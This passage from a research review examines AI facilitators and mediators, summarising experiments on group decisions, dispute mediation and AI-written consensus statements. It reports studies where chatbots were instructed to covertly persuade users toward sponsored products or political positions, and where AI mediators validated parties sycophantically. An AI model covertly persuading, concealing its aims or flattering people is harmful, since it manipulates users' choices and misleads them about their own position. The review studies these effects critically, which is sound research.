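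*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) cites both experiments as evidence of an illusion of inclusion, but that description fits only the charity study. Whether a facilitator brings in quiet people seems to depend on the task and on how persistently it calls on them, and a survey cannot establish whether it has brought them in.

### Steering can improve a decision

The extra facts did not help the groups choosing a city. They picked the best city 31% of the time with no facilitator, 30% with a human and 23% with GPT-4o, and these differences could easily be due to chance. A later experiment was more successful.

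Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member's information favoured a different candidate. After each new message, a language model scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. If the highest score exceeded 70 out of 100, a second step wrote the message. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings or the correct answer.

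With a facilitator, 56.5% of groups agreed unanimously on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without one. This is much more steering than in the charity study, but few people would object to it, because the groups came closer to the choice they would have made if they had known all the facts.

Part of the gain may just reflect more agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and facilitated groups were more likely to be unanimous about a candidate, right or wrong. Members' shares of the writing were about as unequal as without a facilitator, so a group can decide better without its members contributing more equally.

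In half of the facilitated groups, each member had a private AI facilitator, an arrangement similar to caucus. These groups were exactly as accurate as those with a shared facilitator, but their members liked the arrangement less, and some complained that people received different messages. This may matter to mediators who rely on caucus, because people seem to mind not knowing what others are being told, even when the private messages are harmless.

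The hiring task in this experiment had a correct answer, but most public questions do not. If a facilitator shifts a group's view on prisons or asylum, as may have happened with the Habermas Machine, nobody can check whether the new view is correct. The shift then has to be judged more by how the facilitator influenced the group.

### Influence that people do not notice

Experiments outside group discussion give a better idea of how often people notice an AI system's influence. In these studies, researchers biased the system on purpose.

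Writing assistants are the closest comparison to a facilitator that suggests wording. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023) reported that an assistant with a built-in opinion about social media affected both what people wrote and what they later said they believed. A larger study published in *Science Advances* tested biased autocomplete on questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the study involved more than 2,500 people, and those who saw the biased suggestions ended almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted toward that position. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

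Conversation can have a stronger effect on choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. If a participant suspected that some books were being promoted, their detection score in the table is the share of those books that really were. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero.

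| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Arguing for the sponsored books nearly tripled how often people chose them, while putting them first made little difference. Only 22.3% of people in the plain persuasion version said they noticed any bias. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect.

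This kind of influence has limits, however. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A single openly persuasive conversation moved others by 0.36, about ten times as much. Users also noticed the covert persuasion to some extent, rating that chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it.

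The hidden version had little effect partly because chances to use it were rare. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the argument. A facilitator would have such chances more often, because the group has gathered to discuss the very subject on which it might be biased. Even people who heard the chatbot's argument moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, far less than after an open conversation. Passing remarks seem to persuade much less than sustained argument, which is mildly reassuring about a facilitator that keeps its messages short.

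### When is the influence undue?

Influence is undue only if it bypasses or overrides someone's own judgement, so a changed outcome alone does not prove undue influence, as the hiring experiment shows. Whether anyone intended the influence, whether people knew about it, and how it worked all matter, but not equally.

Definitions of AI manipulation focus mainly on intent and concealment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and human autonomy. The chatbot that concealed its sales pitch fits both definitions, but the shift away from the Global Fund for Women fits neither, because nobody had asked the facilitator to disfavour the fund.

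The charity would lose the same money whether or not the bias was intended, and participants would be no better placed to object to an accidental bias than to a planned one. Intent matters more for deciding how far to blame the developer, and it can change. If a company discovers that its facilitator regularly disfavours one kind of cause and does nothing about it, the company can no longer call the effect unintended.

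Disclosure gives people only limited protection against a chatbot's influence. The "Sponsored" labels left most of the chatbot's effect intact. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested a stronger warning on 2,144 Americans who were about to discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Those told that the model was biased against their own party argued back more, and its persuasive effect on them was 28% smaller than on people who had no warning. A notice that an AI facilitator may be biased therefore gives people a reason for caution, but it would not make a slanted summary fair.

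The best way to judge a facilitator's influence is by how it works. Someone who hears a reason can examine it and reject it. The facilitators in the hiring experiment mostly helped people find and weigh one another's reasons, which supports people's own judgement. Framing is more doubtful, because a figure that the facilitator keeps repeating can start to seem like the group's position even though no one argued for it. Selective summary is worse, because people respond to an incomplete account of the discussion. They could check it against the chat, but hardly anyone will do so in five minutes while also reading several hundred words from the facilitator.

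A facilitator's influence should therefore count as undue when it changes a decision in a way participants could not reasonably notice or answer. Misreporting someone's position, inventing urgency and persistently focusing on one option would all qualify if they affected the result. Openly arguing for one side usually would not, although it would break a facilitator's promise to be neutral.

One practical check is to tell people afterwards how the system influenced them and let them reconsider. Salvi and colleagues had participants choose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then choose again after learning which books were sponsored. In the persuasion versions, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, and most people who had first chosen to keep it did so again. Before its decision became final, a group could similarly see where the facilitator's summaries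 departed from the chat. The test is imperfect, since people may stand by a choice because the persuasion worked.

### Would a human facilitator do any better?

Defenders of AI facilitators can fairly reply that every facilitator changes outcomes. Someone has to decide which point to take up next, and each choice helps some options more than others. The British divorce mediators regularly made such choices with a preferred result in mind. Parisi and colleagues did not test human facilitators, so their study cannot show that an AI model steers more than a person would.

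A group without a facilitator is not a neutral baseline either, because influence goes to whoever proposes a figure at the right moment. In one unfacilitated chat, a participant proposed 50% for children, 30% for oceans and 20% for women, and the other two accepted it within seconds. An unfacilitated result shows what the group would choose without a facilitator, which is not necessarily what its members wanted most.

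The available comparison between AI and human facilitators is limited. The human facilitators in the study by Alsobay and colleagues were ordinary participants with brief instructions, and neither they nor GPT-4o significantly changed which city the groups chose. With about 70 groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed a shift as large as the one in the charity study.

Even if people and models steer equally hard, a single model with a consistent bias would have a larger combined effect across many meetings. Human facilitators have different biases, so across a thousand meetings some of their effects will cancel out, whereas the model would push in the same direction each time. A small shift that hardly matters to one committee could then matter a great deal to a charity, or to a city consulting its residents. An experiment comparing trained facilitators with AI models should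 therefore measure how far each moves a group's decision and whether the shifts are in the same direction across groups.

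## Do AI mediators respect the parties' choices in two-party disputes?

A party to a mediation can always refuse to settle, and mediators' codes of ethics protect that right. Researchers who test AI mediators have mostly counted a refusal as a failure. They measure how often the parties agree, how much they gain and how angry they sound, but seldom whether they felt free to refuse.

### A dispute over a jersey

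In September 2026, Hale and Gratch published the experiment that most resembles an actual mediation. In it, 164 people played the seller in a dispute over a jersey. The customer thinks the wrong jersey arrived, the seller thinks the customer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the customer every time, because the researchers wanted a buyer who would create conflicts that needed mediating. They told the sellers this afterwards.

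Of the sellers, 59 had no mediator, 55 had an AI mediator and 50 had a crowdworker mediator. Most of the disputes therefore involved only one human.

Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among four aims. On average they gave 39 to avoiding a refund, 30 to getting the buyer's review taken down, 16 to keeping their own review up and 15 to receiving an apology. The buyer's priorities were fixed at 57 points for a refund, 16 for removing the seller's review, 14 for keeping its own review and 13 for an apology. Both kinds of mediator could see how both sides' points were divided.

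GPT-5 mini decided when the AI mediator should step in, and the larger GPT-5 wrote its messages. The researchers had tested several intervention thresholds on recorded disputes, and chose seven out of ten because it produced more interventions in those that ended without a deal. One listed reason to intervene is that a party is making unreasonable demands. To apply it, a mediator has to decide whose position is unreasonable, which is hard to do impartially.

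### Calmer sellers, but no clear gain in settlements

| | No mediator | AI mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes that ended without agreement | 54.2% | 47.3% | 58.0% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | None | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| Share of opportunities at which the mediator suggested a trade-off | None | 38% | 7% |
| Seller's negative emotion after an intervention (scale of 0 to 1) | No significant change | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 | No significant change |

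The differences in settlement rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The rates also mix human decisions with GPT-4o's, because either side could walk away. In a dialogue that Hale and Gratch publish as an example of failure, the seller signs off angrily, but the AI buyer ends the dispute.

The result on emotion is firmer. Mediators tend to step in when tempers are high, and tempers might cool without them, so the researchers had GPT-5 mini mark the points at which it would have intervened in the unmediated disputes. The sellers' negative emotion did not fall significantly there. However, another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions, and its scores correlated moderately with people's ratings for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The measure of negative emotion adds all three together. A fall in negative emotion also doesn't necessarily mean that sellers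 chose more freely, since people often calm down when they give in.

To study joint value, the researchers calculated how much room each pair had for a mutually useful trade:

integrative potential = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sides' points

Cosine similarity is close to 1 when both sides care about the same things in the same proportions. A seller with average priorities would have a potential of about 0.08, because both sides care most about the refund. A seller who put all 100 points on removing the bad review would have a potential of about 0.77, because the buyer cares little about the review and could trade its removal for a refund.

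Where the potential was higher, pairs with an AI mediator tended to gain more points in total than pairs with a human one, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it cannot show that an AI mediator creates more value than the parties would find by themselves.

The paper reports no results on fairness. The Subjective Value Inventory, a standard questionnaire, covers how fair people found a negotiation, and Hale and Gratch cite earlier work that used it in a similar dispute.

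### Who thinks of the terms?

The human and AI mediators differed most in how often they proposed trades. The human mediators were usually vague, for example pointing out that both sides would have to compromise, while the AI mediator proposed specific packages. One of its messages offered two options. In the first, the buyer would apologise and the seller would remove its review and give 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey and pay the postage in exchange for a full refund, and both sides would post neutral updates.

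Hale and Gratch see this as a sign that language models lean towards evaluative mediation. By contrast, AFCC's 2025 Family Standards require a mediator to encourage the parties to generate options themselves. The Maryland results on eliciting give that rule some support, but the results on offering solutions do not. The AI mediator did more than issue proposals, as it also asked more questions about the parties' positions than the human mediators did.

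The content of the proposals matters as much as their number. Both packages in that message cost the seller money, and neither mentions the possibility of stopping. The seller can say no, but the published instructions do not tell the mediator to remind people that they may refuse its suggestions. The family code requires mediators to give this reminder, and the instructions could include it in one sentence.

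A mediator who sees both sides' points can also reveal them through the deals it proposes. The Model Standards forbid a mediator to convey, "directly or indirectly", anything learned in a private session without the speaker's consent. If a seller has privately given the apology two points out of 100, and the mediator keeps proposing deals without one, the buyer can work out that the seller doesn't care about it. A good trade-off proposal almost has to use such information, so a mediator who wants to use it should ask for consent first.

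### Paying people to settle

Sellers earned $3.50 for taking part and up to $3 more for a good deal. If either side walked away, the seller got no bonus, and the human mediator also lost the bonus for joint gains, which was worth between $1.50 and $3. Nobody could leave during the first eight messages.

These rules make sense in a laboratory, where people need a reason to take the task seriously, but they make walking away look worse than it would be for a real seller. If the seller walks away, the buyer gets no refund and the seller's review stays up. Based on the average seller's priorities, that outcome is worth about 55 points out of 100, but Hale and Gratch scored it as zero.

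Suppose instead that the seller agrees to a full refund and both sides take down their reviews. The seller now has 30 points and the buyer 73, for a total of 103, compared with about 69 if the seller had left. But the seller would have had 55 points by leaving, so a mediator who brought about this deal would have raised the joint score while leaving the seller worse off by the seller's own priorities. Real sellers may have reasons to end a dispute that the points do not capture, such as avoiding further complaints. Even so, because every walk-away scores zero, a mediator can improve the results just by getting more people to settle.

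Mediators' codes are meant to remove this kind of incentive. The Model Standards forbid charging in a way that impairs impartiality (a *shall not*) but only discourage fees that depend on the outcome (a *should not*). The 2025 Family Standards forbid such fees.

Different contingent fees cause different problems. If the mediator in the roof dispute earns 10% of what the homeowner pays, a $9,000 settlement brings in $300 more than a $6,000 one, so the mediator has a reason to favour the builder. A flat $500 for any settlement favours neither side, but it gives the mediator a reason to keep the builder from choosing a trial, even if a trial would be better for the builder. The bonus in the jersey experiment was closer to the flat fee, so it threatened self-determination more than impartiality.

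Some people think the ban on contingent fees goes too far. The Hawaii State Judiciary's *Costs and Fees*, part of its guidelines for mediators, records an unresolved debate over whether sophisticated parties should be able to choose such a fee. It sets out three possible rules, from a complete ban to permission when both sides have competent advice, and notes that virtually every standard that addresses the question has prohibited these fees. *Contractarian Economics and Mediation Ethics* (Peppet, 2003) argues for letting parties customise a mediator's neutrality in this way. The argument is reasonable for two companies whose lawyers negotiate the mediator's pay, but much weaker for a customer who opens a complaint on a shopping site and has no idea how the site pays for its mediation software.

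The vendor of an AI mediator can have the same incentive. A company that charged marketplaces for each complaint its software settled would, in effect, be charging a contingent fee.

A settlement rate is therefore a poor measure of success. It can rise because a mediator helps people find good terms, but also because the mediator wears them down or because leaving is expensive. A mediator who helps someone see that an offer is worse than going to court can lower the rate. Under the 2025 Family Standards, mediators should not advertise their settlement rates. A larger study might confirm that parties walk away from fewer AI-mediated disputes, but it would also need to compare each deal with what the parties would have had without a deal.

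### Preparing people before they meet

An AI mediator can affect people's choices before any negotiation begins. In pre-mediation, a mediator talks privately with each party to find out what they want and help them prepare. Mediators often skip this step. In an earlier survey, Wissler and Hinshaw found that mediators held no substantive talks before the session in 34% of civil cases and 61% of family cases.

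*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tested an AI mediator with 38 students. Each student imagined sharing a home with two people who had different ideas about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty prepared with the AI and 18 with a professional mediator, each in a private conversation of eight to ten minutes. They answered a questionnaire before and after the conversation.

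The system uses GPT-4o in four roles. One estimates the person's priorities and mood, and another conducts the conversation in eight stages, from building rapport to considering the roommates' views. A third checks every message before the person sees it, and a fourth writes a one-page report for the human mediator who will run the joint session.

| Measure | AI mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|
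| Trust in the mediator (1 to 5) | 2.80 to 3.47* | 3.09 to 3.73* |
| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone | 3.27 to 4.07* | 3.18 to 3.91* |
| Confidence in negotiating | 3.53 to 3.87 | 2.91 to 3.82* |
| Feeling prepared to stay true to one's principles | 3.60 to 4.07* | 4.09 to 4.27 |
| Feeling prepared to handle frustration | 3.13 to 3.73* | 2.91 to 3.36 |
| Mediator's messages that validated the person | 36.6% | 18.9% |
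| Average change in how important the issues seemed | +0.20 | −0.36 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Bergen and Kraus conclude that the two kinds of preparation were broadly comparable, but the study was too small to establish this. Some questionnaire answers are also probably missing. If people gave whole-number ratings, an average from 20 people would be a multiple of 0.05, but one reported average is 3.47. All the AI averages could come from 15 respondents, and all the human ones from 11.

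The system estimated what people cared about more accurately than the human mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.95 for the humans. Those estimates go into the report for the human mediator, which lists where the person is flexible and might compromise. A mediator could use the list to find a good trade or to decide whom to push. Bergen and Kraus warn that a summary could misrepresent a party's interests. The obvious safeguard is to let the person read and correct the report before the mediator sees it.

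### Can private validation mislead someone?

The AI validated people nearly twice as often as the professionals did. In one published exchange, a participant doesn't want to dust or vacuum. The AI replies that this is reasonable as a preference, then suggests offering to do something else. Some participants found it "too positive".

Mediators validate people too, often for good reason. Someone who feels heard may be more willing to listen, and someone surer of their own priorities may be harder to push into a bad deal. Recognising that a person is upset is also different from telling them that they are right. The second is dangerous, particularly when a neutral says it, because people do not discount a neutral's words as they would an advocate's. This concern underlies Opinion 518.

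An AI mediator preparing both sides of the roof dispute might tell the builder that it is reasonable to want full payment for finished work, and tell the homeowner that it is reasonable to refuse to pay for a leaking roof. Each remark is defensible on its own, but the builder and the homeowner may each arrive believing that the mediator, having heard both sides, thinks theirs is the better case. This could easily happen with Bergen and Kraus's system, because they designed it to prepare every party at once.

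Their results are consistent with that worry. After talking to the AI, participants rated the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a human rated them as less important. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that people were hardening their positions. But they did not test whether validation caused this, and they did not ask participants how likely they thought they were to get what they wanted.

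Better evidence comes from a study of ordinary chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of an AI model, one that validated their actions and one that did not. Those who used the validating version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

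Cheng and colleagues also found that validation had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. This matters for mediators because looking objective is much of what they offer. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but telling them did not weaken the effect.

The experiments compared validation with disapproval, so part of the gap in how right people felt may come from criticism making them less sure of themselves. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. A mediator, human or AI, who listens politely in private may therefore be wrong to assume that the party knows they have not taken a side. The study also did not measure people's chances in court or in bargaining. Private validation can probably mislead a party about the strength of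 their position, but nobody has yet shown this in a mediation.

Bergen and Kraus found that they could reduce validation. In the original system, the checking model rejected only 2.6% of messages, because a friendly remark seldom looks wrong by itself and the problem builds up over a conversation. For a second group of 22 students, they made the checking model stricter and told the system to challenge vague answers, ask how a roommate might see things differently, and test whether the person's hopes were realistic. Validation fell to 16.8% of messages, slightly below the human rate.

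The students still became more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. A vendor that tuned its product to user ratings might well restore the flattery. The paper does not report whether the second group became more flexible about the issues, so it is unclear whether the change solved the problem that prompted it.

### Skilled mediators and slow agreement

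*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to play every party in six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School's training materials, with no human participants. Each exercise has several parties and issues. In one, a drug company and a health insurer are deadlocked over a contract for a new medicine. The simulated parties had an accommodating, avoiding (putting off contentious topics) or competing style, or no assigned style.

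The researchers compared no mediator with two kinds of AI mediator. The generic one had simple instructions. The "socially intelligent" one looked for misunderstandings, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and communication breakdowns, then drafted three possible strategies and used the best. GPT-4.1 rated how much each pair agreed, and the table gives the average rise in that rating from the first ten turns to the last ten.

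| Parties' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7% | 20.1% | 22.6% |
| Avoiding | 17.5% | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| No assigned style | 11.4% | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| Competing | 6.8% | 7.0% | 10.7% |

The more sophisticated mediator helped most when the parties were competing. When the parties were avoiding, the negotiation went better on this measure without a mediator. Perhaps those parties were settling the easy topics first, and the mediator kept bringing them back to the hard ones.

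Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score how well each intervention dealt with the problem at hand. The scores did not correlate with whether agreement then rose faster (0.01), and agreement often dipped after an intervention that scored well. They suggest that entrenched parties reject even good suggestions, and that skilled mediators bring hidden disagreements into the open, which they call "constructive friction". The Maryland custody results fit this explanation, since reflecting went with fewer agreements on the day but better communication later.

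The explanation is plausible, but the simulation cannot confirm it. The correlation could also be near zero because the skill scores were mostly noise, although human raters broadly agreed with them. The simulation also ends with the dispute, so it cannot show whether an honest argument would benefit the parties later. The study is most useful as a warning to developers that a mediator's skill and the speed of agreement are different things.

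### Measuring whether people were free to choose

Hale and Gratch write in their ethics statement that an AI mediator must not harm self-determination or impose a solution. None of the three studies measured whether an AI mediator did either of these things, or reported whether people felt pressured to agree, understood that they could refuse, or later regretted a deal. Bergen and Kraus's participants did not go on to negotiate, and Liu and colleagues did not use human parties.

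Some of this would be easy to add, for example by reusing the Maryland questions about pressure, control and later satisfaction. Sellers in the jersey experiment also restated their priorities afterwards, and these correlated only moderately with their original ones (0.58 on average). Comparing that correlation across the three conditions would show whether sellers changed their minds more with an AI mediator present, but not whether they had good reasons.

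Testing whether parties are free to leave would require a different experiment. Researchers could let sellers leave at any point from the first message onward and pay those who do what the status quo is worth under their own point scheme, instead of nothing. If sellers with an AI mediator then accepted more deals worth less to them than leaving than sellers without one did, the mediator would be producing settlements at their expense. Giving everyone a day to cancel would also measure regret directly.

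## Do AI-written group statements treat majority and minority views impartially?

Standard II of the Model Standards requires mediators to be impartial, meaning free from favoritism, bias or prejudice. In a two-party dispute, someone who thinks the mediator favored the other side can refuse the deal. But in a group of five, the others can outvote someone who objects to a group statement, and the statement can still be worded as the view of the whole group.

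The codes do not specify how much weight three people should get against two, because mediators rarely need to know. If three partners own the building firm, the homeowner's consent still counts for as much as all of theirs combined. A tool that writes one text for a divided group has to weigh the majority against the minority, and its rule for choosing among candidate texts partly determines how.

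### Three rules, three winners

Suppose five people discuss lowering the voting age to 16. Ana, Ben and Chloe are in favour, and Dev and Ewa are against. A system drafts three statements. Statement A calls for votes at 16 without conditions. Statement B proposes a trial in local elections and sets out the opponents' worries. Statement C only calls for schools to teach more about politics. Everyone rates each statement from 1 to 7.

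| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Ewa | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: votes at 16 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| B: local trial | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.8 | 3 |
| C: more teaching | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

If the system picks the option with the highest average, the group gets B. If it goes only by the least satisfied person, the group gets C, which nobody dislikes or much wants.

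The Habermas Machine uses a third rule, the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time using people's rankings. If A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, A wins. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then looks at chains of victories, rates each chain by its narrowest victory, and picks the statement with the strongest chains against its rivals.

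In this example, the ranked vote makes no concession to Dev and Ewa. Each of A's supporters rates B one point lower than A, and each opponent rates it two points higher, but rankings do not record how strongly people feel. There is a good reason to leave that out, because, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out, combining ratings assumes one person's 6 means the same as another's, and people could gain an advantage by exaggerating. If Ana rated B at 1 instead of 6, its average would fall to 3.8 and A would win under the averaging rule too.

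Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the Schulze method is "inherently majoritarian" and may therefore be the wrong tool for finding common ground. They propose giving every coalition a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition can block a statement if

share of candidates that all its members prefer to the statement > 1 − coalition's share of the people

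Dev and Ewa are 40% of the group, so to block A they must both prefer more than 60% of the candidate statements to it. They can block it because they both prefer B and C, which are 67% of the candidates. Ana, Ben and Chloe can block C in the same way. No coalition can block B, the compromise, so it is the only statement left.

This is closer to mediation than a majority vote, because it gives a minority limited power to refuse. But that power depends on what the model writes. If the system had drafted three versions of A alongside B and C, Dev and Ewa would prefer only two of the five candidates (40%) to any of those versions, too few to block them. Chooi and colleagues accept that organisers must choose a source of candidates that voters broadly trust.

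The Schulze method avoids this weakness because duplicates don't affect its result, but Chooi and colleagues argue that this protection has a drawback. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that voters regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins, even though it is not typical of what the model wrote.

### The candidates matter as well as the rule

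Bakker and colleagues tested how much the rule matters in practice in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, which describes the forerunner of the Habermas Machine. Their 2022 system predicted how far each person would agree with each of 16 candidates, then combined the predictions with a formula from welfare economics:

group score = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

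Here u is one person's predicted agreement, and α sets how heavily the formula penalizes inequality. At α = 0, the score is the plain average. As α rises, low ratings count for more, until only the least satisfied person's rating matters. In the voting-age example, B still beats C at α = 3, by 4.05 to 4, but loses at α = 4, by 3.84 to 4.

When people rated the statements, the choice of rule did not reliably change the group's average or lowest level of agreement. Bakker and colleagues note that statements chosen for their average appeal already did better with the strongest dissenters than those from simpler systems. Another possible reason is that one model wrote all 16 candidates. If they were all similar compromises, choosing a different one would have made little difference to anyone.

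In the same experiments, on questions that divided the group, one of the system's statements won at least mild agreement from every member in 40.8% of rounds. This suggests that a tool held to the mediator's rule, which requires everyone's consent, would have ended most of those discussions without a statement.

The later system, the Habermas Machine, did little more to vary its candidate statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say it had no special mechanism to make them diverse or representative, and only avoided proposing exactly the same one twice. They also worry that it might predict people's rankings less accurately when those people write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words.

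Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that holding a fair vote on statements a model has already written gives the model a new form of agenda control. Their system instead builds fairness into the writing, composing a statement one word or part of a word at a time. For each participant, a language model estimates how likely that person would be to write each possible continuation. The system then searches for the wording that scores best with the participant who likes it least.

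By this measure, its statements served the least satisfied person better than the Habermas Machine's. But language models supplied the scores, so it is unknown whether real dissenters would agree. The approach could also produce something like statement C, which offends nobody because it avoids the question.

### Several statements instead of one

A system can avoid choosing between majority and minority by writing more than one statement. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) designed a process that produces a short list of statements and is guaranteed not to ignore any sufficiently large group with a shared view.

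Suppose 100 people are to be represented by five statements, so that each statement stands for 20 people. If 20 of them hold similar views and would all rate some possible statement at 5 or higher, the process guarantees that at least one of the 20 will be matched with a statement they rate that highly. The guarantee covers any statement that could be written, even one the model never generates. But the other 19 might be less happy with their statements, and a like-minded group of fewer than 20 has no guarantee at all.

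The process builds the list by searching for a statement and a group of 20 people whose lowest rating of that statement is as high as possible. It adds the statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the search among the remaining 80.

The proof assumes that the language model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In practice, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), proves a weaker guarantee that holds even when the model makes some errors. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) called the original process the only method so far with provable guarantees of representation, though Chooi and colleagues have since proved guarantees for choosing a single statement.

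Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy. They collected opinions from 100 US residents, produced five statements, and matched each person in a second sample of 100 to one of them. In that second sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is an impressive result for such a divisive subject, but the five statements describe the disagreement without resolving it. That may be what a council needs when it consults its residents, but it doesn't help a group that has to endorse a single text.

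### How much weight did minority views get?

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tried to measure directly how the Habermas Machine's single statements balance majority and minority views. They used the software from their test for bias to place every text on a line from disagreement to agreement, then treated each group statement's position as a weighted average of the group members' positions. If four people's opinions are at 10 and one person's is at 0, a statement at 8 gives the minority a weight of 0.2, equal to its share of the group.

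Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues think the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision moves toward the critics. If so, the extra weight is not favoritism, because everyone had the same chance to object and the minority used it to raise their stronger objections.

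The outside raters found no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human ones in fairness or in coverage of the minority view. The article's summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. This may refer to another question, on which raters thought the machine's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, and that result does count in favour of its impartiality. But the raters saw only first drafts, so their ratings do not cover the revised statements, which gave minorities more weight.

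Participants' own opinions still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. This could happen even if the statements were proportional. A statement that gives the minority a weight of 0.36 lies 64% of the way from the minority's position to the majority's. If everyone moves a tenth of the way toward the statement, the minority moves by 6.4% of the distance between the two sides and the majority by 3.6%. The experiments do not establish that this explains the shift, but a proportional statement is not neutral in its effects.

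The weights are averages over many groups, and Chooi and colleagues point out that a good average does not protect the minority in any particular group. The weights also rest on the same rough measure as the test for bias.

A more basic problem is that the line doesn't measure the reasons a text gives. "We favour votes at 16, though some of us have doubts" could fall at nearly the same point on it as "We favour votes at 16, though some of us think parents would decide how their children vote". Both mention the doubters, but only the second gives their argument. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves a new way of framing the issue, which no mixture of the original opinions would capture.

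### What AI summaries leave out

In a large public consultation, people may have even less protection. An official may read an AI summary of thousands of comments without the commenters ever ranking, criticising or seeing the summary.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise such comments. To score the summaries, the researchers trained a separate model on 3,600 human judgements. They then asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. Each participant also said whether their view differed from most people's.

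Every model represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. Opinions that software identified as unusual in content also scored lower, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers split the opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

These gaps look small, but so does the spread between models, as the best and worst of the 18 differed by only 0.07 in overall quality. The main weakness is the scoring model, whose scores correlated with individual human judgements at only about 0.48, though this was better than any general-purpose model tested. Self-described minorities also tended to write with less certainty, which may make it harder to tell whether a summary covers their opinions. There is good evidence of some neglect of minority views, but the size of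 the effect is less certain. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as also showing that the order of the comments matters, but the study's analysis found no meaningful effect of order.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates. Most of the models represented some speakers less accurately than others because of when they spoke, and two small models entirely left out many people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Summaries were also less faithful to people who did not speak English, and more faithful to left-of-centre parties, mainly because they left out less of what those parties said. A human mediator who did this, even unintentionally, would be failing the duty of impartiality.

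Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not correct the speaking-order bias. Summarising each speech separately before combining the summaries reduced it, though differences by party and language remained. This is modestly encouraging for the plan to scale up the Habermas Machine by merging statements from many small tables. However, the parliamentary method started with individual speakers, while the plan would start with group statements, so a view left out of a table's statement would not be restored later.

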